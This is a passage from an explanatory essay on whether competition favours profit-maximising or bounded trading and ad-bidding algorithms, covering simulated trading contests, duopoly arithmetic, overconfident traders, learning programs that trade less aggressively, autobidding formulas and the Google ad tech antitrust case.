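| Contest | Computation takes no time | Programs run in parallel |
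|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 7,095 to 2,405 | 7,370 to 2,130 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 to 1,739 | 4,383 to 5,117 |
| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 to 3,988 | 4,300 to 5,199 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 to 2,962 | 2,574 to 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX, which does the most computation, went from winning 69% of its sessions against ZIP to winning 27%, and it even lost to ZIC's one line of code. AA still beat ZIC easily, so some calculation remained worth its cost. (The counts for AA against ZIP in the first simulator add up to 9,320 instead of 9,500, but the missing sessions could not have changed the winner.)

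The mix of traders mattered as well. In the parallel simulator, AA could still beat ZIP when AA traders were a small minority, but not once they made up more than half the market. In both simulators, GDX beat ZIC when GDX was rare and lost when it was common. If profits determined how many copies of each program were running, GDX would spread while it was rare and shrink once it was common, so the market would probably end up with both. Whether selection favoured more search or less would then depend on how many programs were already searching.

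### Slower programs that gained

The follow-up, *Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020), had more mixed results. It added SHVR and GVWY and ran 1,140,000 sessions, with both fixed and moving prices. AA beat all five other programs at fixed prices, even when the programs ran in parallel, and won 12,441 sessions to ZIP's 6,559. But it lost narrowly to ZIP when the price moved, by 9,769 sessions to 9,231.

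If running in parallel did nothing except penalize slow programs, the slower program in each contest should have lost ground. In several contests with a moving price, it gained a great deal:

| Slower program against faster one | Computation takes no time | Programs run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP against ZIC | 8,753 to 10,247 | 17,025 to 1,975 |
| GDX against AA | 3,580 to 15,420 | 10,303 to 8,697 |
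| GDX against SHVR | 3,858 to 15,142 | 16,375 to 2,625 |

The parallel simulator must therefore change something else too. In the first simulator, each program can quote about once per simulated second, and every program updates its calculations after each order. In the parallel simulator, each program reads, updates and quotes as fast as it can. That changes how often programs quote and how current their information is, which probably helps some rules more than others. So GDX's collapse against ZIP is consistent with the idea that search is a disadvantage when it delays a program's quotes, but comparing the two simulators can't separate that effect from the other changes.

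GVWY did surprisingly well. With a moving price and programs running in parallel, it beat ZIP by 9,835 to 9,165 and GDX by 13,538 to 5,462, although it never tries to get a good price. It makes money because the exchange fills an incoming order at the price already posted. If GVWY bids its full limit of $1.50 while a seller is offering at $1.10, it pays $1.10 and earns 40 cents. ZIP or GDX might have held out for $1.05 and missed the trade. Like Kaplan's program, GVWY depends on others to quote sensible prices. It earns nothing when another trader accepts its posted quote, so when two GVWY traders trade with each other, the one that arrived second gets the whole gain.

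Under these conditions, no program beat all the others. ZIP came closest, beating four of its five rivals but losing to GVWY.

### Changing only the reaction time

Hanifan and Cartlidge used a cleaner method, which separates the benefit of AA's calculations from the disadvantage of the time they take. They kept the first simulator, in which calculation takes no time, and set each program's reaction time directly. A program with half the reaction time of another acted twice as often.

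At equal speeds, AA earned more than ZIP, ZIC, SHVR or GVWY. As Hanifan and Cartlidge slowed AA by a factor of up to forty, its profits gradually fell until each of the others overtook it. SHVR overtook it before AA had slowed to half its original speed.

They then measured the programs' actual running times over 52 million function calls. GVWY needed 4.2 microseconds, SHVR 6.9, ZIC 7.1, ZIP 8.4 and AA 9.5. At these speeds SHVR acted about 38% more often than AA and earned significantly more. AA's calculations did help, since it won at equal speed, but against SHVR they didn't help enough to make up for the extra 2.6 microseconds AA needed.

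Most other pairs showed no significant difference at the measured speeds. The study didn't include GDX, but it cites earlier measurements that put GDX's reaction time at about ten times AA's, and it predicts that GDX would do worse than SHVR. The result for SHVR is less secure than it looks, because it comes from markets with a fixed price and equal numbers of both programs, with 100 sessions per test. In the parallel simulator, AA beat SHVR by 10,637 to 8,363 across all mixes of the two programs with a fixed price.

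Being faster was sometimes a disadvantage. SHVR earned more against GVWY when SHVR was slower, because GVWY's generous quotes were then already in the book. In markets where every trader used AA, slow sellers earned more than fast ones because buyers' bids tended to improve while the sellers waited. These cases resemble Kaplan's tournament more than the London races, where the advantage came from arriving first.

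### A program that did its searching in advance

A program can avoid some of the trade-off between calculation and speed by doing most of its computation before trading starts. For *DeepTraderX* (2024), Cismaru trained a small neural network on records of 11,880 simulated trading sessions among other programs. Training took about 22 hours on a supercomputer. During trading, the network computes a quote from 13 numbers, such as its limit price and the best bid and offer.

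Cismaru tested the network in the parallel simulator against ZIC, ZIP, GDX and AA, with 500 sessions for each of two mixes. When two copies of the network traded among 38 copies of a rival program, the network earned more than the rival in all four cases. In equal numbers, it earned more than ZIC and GDX, tied with AA and earned less than ZIP. The results again depended on the mix, and a program that can profitably enter a market full of ZIP traders can't necessarily replace them.

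Training and testing both used randomly altered price movements from the same day of trading in IBM shares, so familiarity may have helped the network. Cismaru also left the relationship between response time and profit for future work, so the results don't show how much of the network's success came from responding quickly.

The network was trained only to predict the prices at which other programs had traded, with no reward for profit. It still earned more than GDX, which explicitly calculates the most profitable price. High earnings are therefore poor evidence that a program was built to maximize them. Because this kind of search requires money in advance rather than time during trading, it would favour real firms that can afford the computers.

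### What the contests hold fixed

None of these contests tests a stopping rule. Each program trades until it has filled its order and then waits for the next one, and none stops for the day once it reaches a certain profit. Because the programs don't differ in this trait, the contests can't show whether competition selects for or against it. GVWY is a partial exception to the pursuit of profit, because it accepts any price within its limit, even one that earns it nothing. But it takes every order it gets, so its success doesn't show whether a program can stop early and still do well.

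The contests are also an imperfect test of search effort, because GDX follows a different rule from ZIC rather than the same rule with more computation. That rule may suit some markets and not others. To isolate effort, a researcher would have to run one program with several limits on computation and penalize it for the time it takes. The best commercial programs may behave differently from all of these, but, as Cliff points out, their owners keep them secret.

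The program that wins the most sessions may not make the most money. A program that finishes one cent ahead of its rival in 60% of sessions and ten cents behind in the other 40% wins more often, but earns an average of 3.4 cents less per session. If capital followed profits, the program with fewer wins would spread. Cliff (2019), Hanifan and Cartlidge, and Cismaru compared profits directly, but the largest parallel experiments report only wins.

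The Bristol experiments also did not replace losing programs with copies of winners, unlike the language-model market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The researchers set the mix of programs in advance and restored it for every session. Their results show which program does better in a given mix, but the mix changes as a successful program's share grows, and for GDX and ZIC a change in the mix was enough to change which one won.

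## Can a trader that does not maximize its own profit earn more than one that does?

A trader that does not maximize its own profit can earn more than one that does if it is large enough to move prices and its rivals adjust to its behavior. A program that pursues sales as well as profit can then cause a profit-maximizing rival to trade less, and so earn more than a profit maximizer would have in its place. The simulated contests couldn't show this because nearly all the programs in them had the same objective and differed only in how they pursued it.

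### Two firms and a bonus

Suppose only two firms sell a product (a duopoly), both make it at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If its rival sells q units, a firm earns the most by selling (12 − q)/2. When both firms maximize profit, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

Now the first firm's owner adds a bonus of 3 per unit sold to the objective of the firm's program. Nobody pays the bonus, which exists only in the program's calculations. The program acts as if the price were 3 higher, so it sells (15 − q)/2 when its rival sells q. Neither firm would change its quantity in response to the other's only if the first sells 6 and the second sells 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and its profit-maximizing rival earns 9.

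The first firm gains only because its rival cuts its sales from 4 units to 3. If the rival doesn't know about the bonus and keeps selling 4, the first firm's program sells 5.5, the price falls to 2.5 and the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without the bonus. But the rival doesn't have to read the program's code to make this cut, because the quantities approach 6 and 3 if each firm keeps responding to what the other sold last time.

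The owner also has to leave the bonus in place. A trader that maximized only its own profit could threaten to sell 6, but a rival that knew its objective would not cut back to 3 in response, because the trader would then earn more by selling 4.5.

The second owner can add a bonus too. If each owner chooses the most profitable bonus given the other's choice, both choose 2.4.

| | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
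|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 16 | 16 |
| Only the first has a bonus | 18 | 9 |
| Both have bonuses | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Both hold back and sell 3 | 18 | 18 |

When both owners add the bonus, each firm sells 4.8 and earns less than if neither owner had added it. But if only one owner then removed the bonus, that owner's profit would fall further, to 10.24. The two firms together earn the most when each sells 3, but this is hard to sustain because either firm can raise its own profit to 20.25 by selling 4.5 while the other still sells 3.

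### Relative and absolute profit

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) contains a related argument against the view that only profit maximizers survive competition. A firm with market power can lower its own profit while lowering its rivals' profits more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

In the duopoly, the first firm's lead in profit over the second is the difference in their quantities multiplied by the price, or (q₁ − q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂). This lead is largest when q₁ is 6, whatever the rival sells. Against a rival that sells 4 and doesn't adjust, a firm selling 6 earns 12 and the rival earns 8. If the firm also sold 4, each would earn 16. If both firms sell 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

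Whether selection favors selling 6 therefore depends on how it measures success. If an investor funds two programs in one market and closes the one that earned less, the program that sells 6 survives. Now suppose there are thousands of separate two-firm markets, and programs spread according to their average profit across all of them. If a share x of the programs sell 6 and the rest sell 4, the averages are

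sells 4: 16 − 8x

sells 6: 12 − 12x

The program that sells 4 earns more at every value of x. Selection on relative profit therefore favors more aggression than selection on absolute profit, because it rewards a program for reducing its rival's profit.

Trading firms probably face selection on both absolute and relative profit. Alchian's standard of positive profits is absolute. Investors who move their money to last year's best fund select on relative profit. But a fund too small to affect prices can't hurt its rivals by trading more, so both kinds of selection favor the same behavior for that fund.

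### Traders who overrate their information

The same arithmetic applies to two traders who know that a share is underpriced. Suppose it is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. Two profit maximizers buy 4,000 shares each and earn $160 each. If one overestimates the gap as 15 cents and the other knows this, the first buys 6,000 shares and earns $180, while the other buys 3,000 and earns $90. The first trader is trying to maximize profit, but its mistake has the same effect as a bonus of 3.

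Kyle and Wang showed in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (1997) that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational rival, and more than it would earn if it were rational itself. In some versions of their model, two funds both hire overconfident managers and end up worse off than if neither had, like the owners who both add bonuses. Alexandros Benos extended the idea in 1998 to traders whose information only partly agrees.

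*On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) identifies two conditions that both models require. First, other informed traders must recognize the overconfidence, because trading more aggressively lowers expected profit if nobody reacts to it. Second, the informed traders, and especially the overconfident ones, must be numerous or large enough to move prices significantly.

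High-frequency trading often fails to meet these conditions. Exchanges commonly hide who placed an order, and a race worth £2 ends before a rival can adjust. The conditions more plausibly hold when a few large funds trade on similar information for weeks.

A trader may also gain by committing to trade less aggressively, depending on who can see its strategy. Bernhardt and Boulatov, in *Strategic commitment by an informed speculator*, study a single speculator whose strategy is visible to the market makers who set prices. Outside special cases, the speculator profits from committing to a strategy, which may involve trading less aggressively on some information.

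Hirshleifer and Luo's own model needs neither condition, because its traders are too small to affect prices individually. All informed traders receive the same imperfect signal of a share's value and dislike risk, but the overconfident ones underestimate the signal's error. They therefore take larger positions, and profit more from the mispricing that uninformed traders cause. If traders copy whichever type has higher expected profits, the overconfident share of informed traders settles at

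share = A × c / (e − c)

or at 100% if the formula gives more. Here e is the true variance of the signal's error, c is the variance the overconfident traders assume, and A grows with risk aversion, with the volatility of the share's value and with the volatility of uninformed trading. If A and e are both 1, traders who assume half the true variance take over completely, while those who assume a fifth of it settle at 25%. Extreme overconfidence does worse because these traders push prices too far against themselves, which lets rational traders profit by taking the other side.

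This model measures success only by expected profit and leaves out the danger of ruin from large stakes. The overconfident traders earn more on average partly because they take risks that the rational traders decline.

*Overconfidence and Market Performance*, by Wang, Friedman and Bowen, describes an experiment with people in a laboratory market. Each trader saw balls drawn from one of two bags, then traded an asset whose payout depended on which bag it was. If two black balls implied a 69% chance of the good bag, a trader who put the chance at 80% was overconfident by 11 points. Overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in some settings where they knew how accurate everyone's information was, but lowered profits when they did not know this, which is the more realistic case. There was also no evidence that overconfident people traded more, although overconfidence is supposed to raise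 profits through larger trades.

Two owners who each add a bonus face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Joshi, Parker and Bedau found one in a simulated stock market with 26 traders, described in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*. Each trader earned more by adding rules based on recent price patterns, whatever the others did. But all would have earned more if nobody had used these rules, because the rules made prices more erratic and harder to forecast. So the surviving traders may be poorer than the ones they replaced, even if selection favors their trait at every step.

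### Learning programs that hold back

Programs can also learn to behave like the two firms that each sell 3. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. The programs didn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively against one another and earned more than they would have by competing.

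Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In that model, market makers see only the total of all orders, which mixes the informed traders' orders with random ones. Why the programs hold back depends on the amount of random trading, or noise.

When there is little noise, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously while the price stays within a normal range, and aggressively for a time if it moves too far, which suggests that somebody has traded too much. In the duopoly, a firm that sells 4.5 while its rival sells 3 gains 2.25 in that round. If both firms then sell 4 for the next two rounds, it earns 16 instead of 18 in each, so it loses 4 in total, more than it gained by cheating. The strategy doesn't work when noise is heavy, because unusual prices are then poor evidence of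 cheating.

When there is a lot of noise, the programs avoid large orders because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Noise affects large orders more than small ones, so a large order sometimes does very badly by chance. The program then lowers its estimate of the payoff from large orders and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Overestimates tend to be corrected, because the program keeps choosing the action and recording what it earns. In 2026 slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity". Both make it harder to trade without moving the price, and both make prices less informative about what the asset is worth.

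Dou and colleagues released the latest version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in July 2025, while revising it for the *American Economic Review*. It begins with a theoretical model of collusion, then replaces the model's speculators with learning programs, which still sustain the extra profits. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to using the word "collusion" for behavior that involves no agreement or intent, but the choice of word doesn't change what the programs earned.

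These programs had no limit on how much profit they sought. They held back because they had learned, correctly or not, that large orders earned less, so the result is not evidence that selection favors bounded aims. Programs that hold back through price triggers would probably respond to an aggressive newcomer by trading aggressively themselves. Programs that hold back because of over-pruning have no such defense, so a newcomer with better estimates could probably exploit them, much as the firm that sells 4.5 exploits the one that sells 3.

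Better planning need not lead to restraint either. Goldstein's slides describe a second 2025 paper by the three researchers, in which more sophisticated programs learned to buy aggressively together, create a price bubble and then coordinate their selling. The programs made their combined profits by increasing their trading at the right time.

### Traders that accept a good enough price

Michael Wellman's research group at the University of Michigan has tested traders that are closer to satisficers. *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah, Wright and Wellman, 2017) simulates 25 or 66 traders who arrive at random times to buy or sell one share. Each trader picks a random profit to seek, within a set range, and usually posts a quote that would earn it. But the trader takes an existing quote instead if it would earn at least a certain fraction of that profit, called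 the threshold.

Suppose a buyer values a share at 1,000 and seeks a profit of 100. With a threshold of 1, it accepts only offers of 900 or less. With a threshold of 0.4, a profit of 40 is enough, so it accepts any offer up to 960. Using the lower threshold is satisficing on a single trade, but it also increases order aggressiveness, because the trader takes more quotes.

The researchers gave the traders 13 rules to choose from, with different profit ranges and thresholds, and looked for equilibria, which are mixtures of rules where no trader could gain by switching. They found 43 equilibria across 30 versions of the market without a market maker. At least 35 include traders with thresholds below 1, and at least six consist entirely of such traders. In some equilibria every trader uses a threshold of 0.4, and in others every trader uses 0.8, but there are none where every trader uses 0.6.

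Stricter traders survive too. With 66 traders, the most common rule is to pick a target profit between 250 and 500 and accept nothing less. This rule has the largest share in 12 of the 20 equilibria. One version of the market has an equilibrium in which every trader has a threshold of 0.8 and another in which 96% follow the strict rule, so which type survives there could depend on which was common first.

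The threshold of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own, because the researchers tried it only with high profit ranges. A trader that seeks between 500 and 1,000 with a threshold of 0.4 accepts between 200 and 400, which is not far from what the strict rule accepts. Three other pairs of rules allow a fairer comparison, because the rules in each pair differ only in whether the threshold is 0.8 or 1. In the equilibria with 66 traders, the 0.8 versions appear nine times and the strict versions six, so neither has a clear advantage.

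Accepting a smaller profit can pay because a trader may not get another chance to trade. Suppose a trader seeks a profit of 800, and waiting gives it a 40% chance of getting that and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 800 = 320, so a profit maximizer would accept any quote that yields more than 320, which is a threshold of 0.4. When a market maker was always available to trade, the average threshold in an equilibrium never fell below 0.645, so the markets in which every trader had a threshold of 0.4 disappeared.

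Simple threshold rules also hold up well against a program that learns. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman (2018) trained a Q-learning program to choose among ten trading rules, nine of them with a threshold of 0.5, according to market conditions. The program earned only slightly more than well-chosen mixtures of fixed rules. It could only choose among these ten rules, so a more flexible maximizer might have gained more.

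Small details of the threshold rule can change a study's conclusions. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2016 study by Wah and Wellman that used a similar rule. The threshold, as originally described, could be coded in more than one way, and one of these reversed several of the study's main conclusions about splitting trading between two exchanges. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues reused the original equilibria instead of searching for new ones, so we don't know how the choice of coding affects which thresholds survive.

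The thresholds in these markets apply to one trade at a time. A trader that accepts 40 on one share later seeks more, and the researchers judge each rule by its total profit. The results therefore show that satisficing on each trade can be a good way to pursue profit without limit, but not what would happen to a trader that stopped for good once it had made enough.

### When selection reaches the objective

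Competition selects among objectives only when they lead to different actions. In a race to trade on an outdated quote, a profit maximizer and a program with a sales bonus act the same way, so selection favors neither. They act differently when each must decide how much to buy and its orders move the price. A program can then raise its profit by visibly committing to buy more than a maximizer would, and selection on relative profit favors buying even more.

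Bounded designs don't gain from the same effect. If a firm in the duopoly has a visible cap of 3 units, its maximizing rival sells 4.5, and the capped firm earns 13.5 to the rival's 20.25. The cap is profitable only if the rival also limits its sales, for instance because it has a cap too or expects retaliation. If both sell 3 units, each earns 18. A capped program can therefore do well among similar programs and still lose share to a maximizer that joins the market.

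The result changes if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, because a rival may then respond to a higher price by raising its own. Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs, and each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. Two profit maximizers charge 10 and earn 100 each. If one firm commits to charging 12, the other raises its price to 10.8. The first firm then earns 103.68 and its rival earns 116.64. Selection on absolute profit would favor the first firm's program over a maximizer in the same position, but an investor who kept only the higher earner of the two firms would shut the first one down.

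## What decides which bidders win in online ad auctions?

Bidders in online ad auctions seem to win mostly because of what they know about readers and how their bids reach the auction. Few studies measure how hard the bidding software pursues its goal, but some show that bidders' success changed a great deal when their data changed and their goal stayed the same.

Like the program with a sales bonus in the duopoly, much of this software pursues an objective other than maximum profit, usually clicks or sales. It does so within limits that the advertiser sets. This looks like bounded aims surviving in a competitive market, but whether it is depends on what the limits restrict.

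### From a goal and two limits to a bid

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes three autobidding products. In the oldest, the advertiser sets a daily budget and some keywords, and the software tries to get as many clicks as possible. The second tries to get as many sales or sign-ups as possible while keeping their average cost below a target. The third also considers the value of each sale. With a target return of 4, the ads must bring in at least $4 for every dollar spent.

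Suppose an advertiser sets a budget B and a target return τ. The software chooses bids that maximize the total value of the ad slots it wins, subject to

total spending ≤ B

total value ≥ τ × total spending

The best bid is easiest to work out in a truthful auction, where a bidder does best by bidding exactly what an ad slot is worth to it. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but not how much it pays.

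The derivation gives each limit a price. The price of the budget, λ, is the extra value the software could win with one more dollar to spend. The price of the return limit, μ, is the extra value it could win if total value could fall one dollar further short of τ times spending. A slot with value v and cost p uses up p dollars of the budget, which costs λp. It also changes the room left under the return limit by v − τp, which is worth μ(v − τp). The slot is worth buying if

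v − λp + μ(v − τp) > 0

Rearranging gives v(1 + μ) > p(λ + μτ), so the software should buy every slot that costs less than

bid = v(1 + μ) / (λ + μτ)

Bidding this amount in a second-price auction wins exactly those slots. The bid is the same multiple of v for every slot, which *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) calls uniform bidding.

A limit that doesn't affect the bids has a multiplier of zero. If only the budget matters, the software bids v/λ, where v is the slot's value and λ is the budget's multiplier. For example, if an extra dollar would bring in $2.50 of value elsewhere, λ is 2.5 and the software bids 40 cents for each dollar of value. If only the return limit matters, the software bids (v/τ)(1 + 1/μ), where τ is the required value per dollar spent and μ is the return limit's multiplier. This bid is always more than v/τ, which the software can pay for some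 slots because it gets others for less.

### Why a target return is not a level of "enough"

Suppose four clicks are available. Each is worth 10 to the advertiser, and they cost 2, 4, 9 and 12. A profit maximizer bids 10 for each and wins the first three. Software with a target return and no budget limit may win more or fewer:

| Instruction | Clicks bought | Spending | Value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
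| Maximize profit | 3 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Target return of 1.4 | 4 | 27 | 40 | 13 |
| Target return of 2 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Target return of 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

With a target of 1.4, the software bids more than 12 for a click worth 10. It loses 2 on the last click, but its average return is still 40/27, or about 1.48. With a target of 4, it bids between 2 and 4, because a second click would lower its return to 20/6, or about 3.3. The same software can therefore bid more or less than a profit maximizer would, depending on the target the advertiser sets.

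The software is not a satisficer in either case. A satisficer that stops at a profit of 8 would also buy one click here, but if two more became available at a cost of 2 each, it would not buy them because it already has enough. The software with a target of 4 would buy both. Those cheap clicks would then make it bid more for the next one, so it would also buy the click that costs 4, since the four clicks together are worth 40 and cost 10, which meets the target.

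A budget limits how much the software may spend, but it doesn't set a level of results that counts as enough either. A budget of 15 buys the first three clicks, and if every price halved, the same budget would buy all four. In the terms used for AI designs, the budget limits the software's reach but leaves its goal open-ended.

The example also shows that a bidder can win an auction without making money. If the bidder with a target of 1.4 competes against a profit maximizer for a click worth 10 to both, it can outbid the profit maximizer, but it pays 10 and makes no profit.

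### How pacing sets the bid

The formula requires λ and μ, which depend on auctions that haven't happened yet. The software therefore starts with a guess and corrects it as results come in, which is called pacing. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple method that Balseiro and Gur published in 2019 for a profit maximizer with a budget of B to spend over m auctions. It bids v/(1 + α), where α is the price of the budget, and after each auction it sets

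new α = old α + step × (amount paid − B/m)

without letting α fall below zero. Suppose the budget is $1,000 for 10,000 auctions, or ten cents an auction, and the step is 0.01. Winning a slot for 60 cents raises α by 0.005, which lowers later bids slightly. Losing an auction costs nothing, so it lowers α by 0.001. If the software wins more than one auction in six at that price, α keeps rising until it wins less often. When the money runs out, the software stops bidding.

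The return limit can have a similar controller, which raises μ after poor purchases and lowers it after good ones. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, running the two controllers in sequence without coordination can produce poor results and break the limits, but a little coordination works nearly as well as combining them completely.

In truthful auctions, searching harder can gain a bidder little over such methods. If values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, the total shortfall of Balseiro and Gur's method against the best choices in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, the upper limit on the average shortfall per auction is therefore a tenth as large. The method needs only a few arithmetic operations per bid.

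In many auctions, however, bidding what a slot is worth to you is no longer the best strategy. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and Twitter made the same switch for mobile apps in 2020. In a first-price auction, a bidder has to guess what its rivals will bid. If a slot is worth 10 and the best rival bid is equally likely to be 4 or 8, bidding just over 4 earns an average of 3, bidding just over 8 earns 2, and bidding the full 10 earns nothing.

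More careful computation can improve a bidder's results in these auctions. A crude method that treats possible bids as separate options has a shortfall that grows as m^(2/3), where m is the number of auctions. A method that uses the structure of the problem can reduce this to roughly the square root of m. For a million auctions, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. But the better result that Aggarwal and colleagues cite assumes that the bidder learns the best competing bid after each auction, so it depends on information as well as computation.

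### Conversion data and Apple's tracking limits

Everything so far treats v, the value of the slot, as known. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that, in practice, the value is unknown when the software bids and may remain unknown until some time after the auction. The software learns to predict v from conversion data, which are records of who bought something after seeing an ad.

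Suppose a shop earns $50 from each sale and can show an ad to any of 1,000 readers for 40 cents each. Half of the readers have a 2% chance of buying, and the other half never buy. Software that can tell them apart advertises only to the first half, spends $200 and makes an expected profit of $300. For software that can't tell them apart, showing the ad to any reader is worth an average of 50 cents, so it advertises to all of them and makes an expected profit of $100. The second program has the same goal and chooses the best bid its information allows, so computing for longer would not help it.

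Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy created a natural experiment in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so Meta lost much of its information about what Facebook and Instagram users did elsewhere, including what they bought.

*Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compared two kinds of Meta ads from the same advertisers. The software aims conversion-optimized ads at people who are likely to buy, which requires data from outside Meta, and click-optimized ads at people who are likely to click, for which outside data matter less. After Apple's change, the share of viewers who clicked on conversion-optimized ads fell by 37.1% relative to click-optimized ads.

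Much like the experiment on widowbirds' tails, this comparison changes one trait and leaves the rest mostly alone. An advertiser's product, staff and ambition affect both kinds of ads, so they can't easily explain why one kind got worse. However, Meta could adjust its software in response to the policy, so the measured fall reflects any repairs it made, and the loss of data alone might have caused a larger fall.

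Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) extended the study from clicks to the revenue of online shops, a closer measure of business success. The journal version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, reports that firms moved some of their spending from Meta to Google. Firms that had depended more on Meta still lost substantial revenue relative to those that had depended on it less. The UCLA Anderson Review reports a 37% relative decline in revenue growth for the most dependent firms and says small shops suffered most. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ads because firms that rely on Meta may differ in other ways. For example, some may be young and have few other means of finding customers.

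A randomized experiment avoids that problem. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) estimated what more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram would lose if Meta could no longer use outside data to deliver their ads. With that data, the median cost of gaining a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16. With the median loss in effectiveness, it would rise 31% to $49.93. A shop that makes $45 from a new customer, before advertising costs, would go from a profit of about $7 to a loss of about $5. By Alchian's standard of positive profits, its campaign would survive only with the data.

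Neither study measures how much an advertiser gains from having data that its rivals lack. Apple's policy took data from all advertisers at once. When all bidders get worse at recognizing likely buyers, they may stop bidding up the price of reaching them, which would offset part of each bidder's loss. If only one firm lost its data, it would still face the old prices, so it would probably do worse than these estimates suggest.

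### Scale and response time

Large bidders have an advantage in prediction because sales are rare. Suppose one click in a hundred leads to a sale. An advertiser with 1,000 clicks expects ten sales, but chance typically moves that number by about three, so its estimate of the sales rate is off by about a third. After 100,000 clicks, the typical error is about 3%.

Small advertisers can get this accuracy from a platform. Aggarwal and colleagues say the models that predict an ad's value can learn from many advertisers over long periods, so the scale that matters may be the platform's rather than the advertiser's. Wernerfelt and colleagues found that losing outside data would hurt small advertisers disproportionately. This may be because they have few sales records of their own.

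Response time matters less than in trading, because a demand-side platform only has to meet its deadline of about a fifth of a second. As in a batch auction, it can use any remaining time to improve its prediction.

But computing for longer is expensive when there are so many auctions. If a platform receives 20 million opportunities to bid each second and spends one millisecond of processor time on each, it needs 20,000 processors running constantly. Doubling that time would take another 20,000 processors, to improve bids that are usually less than a penny. Whether the extra processors pay for themselves depends on how much they improve the bids, and a firm needs the capital for them before it can find out.

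### Access to the auction

A bidder that predicts well and chooses its bid well can still lose if the auction favors bids that arrive by another route. This kind of favoritism was central to the American case against Google's advertising business. Google's ad exchange is called AdX, and its publisher ad server is called DFP.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for both products and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected a third claim, about the networks through which advertisers buy, because the government had failed to prove that such networks were a separate market (*United States v. Google LLC*, reproduced by FindLaw).

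*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) names several policies that strengthened Google's ad tech monopoly. "First Look" gave AdX, Google's exchange, a chance to buy a slot before other exchanges. "Last Look" let AdX see the best competing bid before it placed its own. Suppose that bid is 6, and an advertiser buying through AdX values the slot at 10. In a sealed first-price auction, the advertiser might bid 5 and lose, or bid 8 and pay about 2 more than necessary. With Last Look, AdX could win the slot for just over 6. Even an advertiser with crude software gets this benefit, and a rival buying through another exchange can't get it by optimizing harder.

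The case is stronger evidence about exchanges than about advertisers' algorithms. It shows that a bid's route affected its chance of winning, but advertisers with very different software could use the same route. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell how much of AdX's success came from better bids, because they didn't know how Google's auctions worked. The Department of Justice (2026) calls them "black-box" auctions and says Google has agreed to disclose how they operate.

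On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to force the sale of AdX but accepted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct, according to Rijo (2026), *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. AdX will have to send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP will have to work with Prebid, open-source software for header bidding. Google will also have to share data with competitors. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports that Google's own proposal had included equal latency and equal data signals for the different routes. That offer suggests that speed and data can depend on the route as well as on the bidder.

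One of the rules directly concerns autobidding. Montoya explains that AdWords, Google's most popular ad-buying tool, may no longer steer bids towards Google's own exchange and ad server unless advertisers' instructions about return on investment call for it. An advertiser's target return could therefore affect where its bid goes as well as how high it is. If the court-appointed monitor accepts a broad reading of this exception, Google could justify much of the old routing by citing advertisers' goals.

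The two sides filed a joint draft of the final judgment on 2 October, marking where they disagree. The government wants Google to open its exchange within six months, while Google wants twelve. Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo described it on 6 October. The rules will last six years and cover display ads on open websites, but not search ads, social media, mobile apps or DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers.

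Once the changes take effect, they could serve as a natural experiment, like the rain between Chicago and New York. They will weaken an advantage in access without changing what any advertiser's software pursues. If different bidders then start to win, access helped decide who won before. Google's wording would let publishers outside the United States wait up to 24 months for the changes. The delay would be bad for those publishers but would give researchers a useful comparison group.

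### Contests with the same data for everyone

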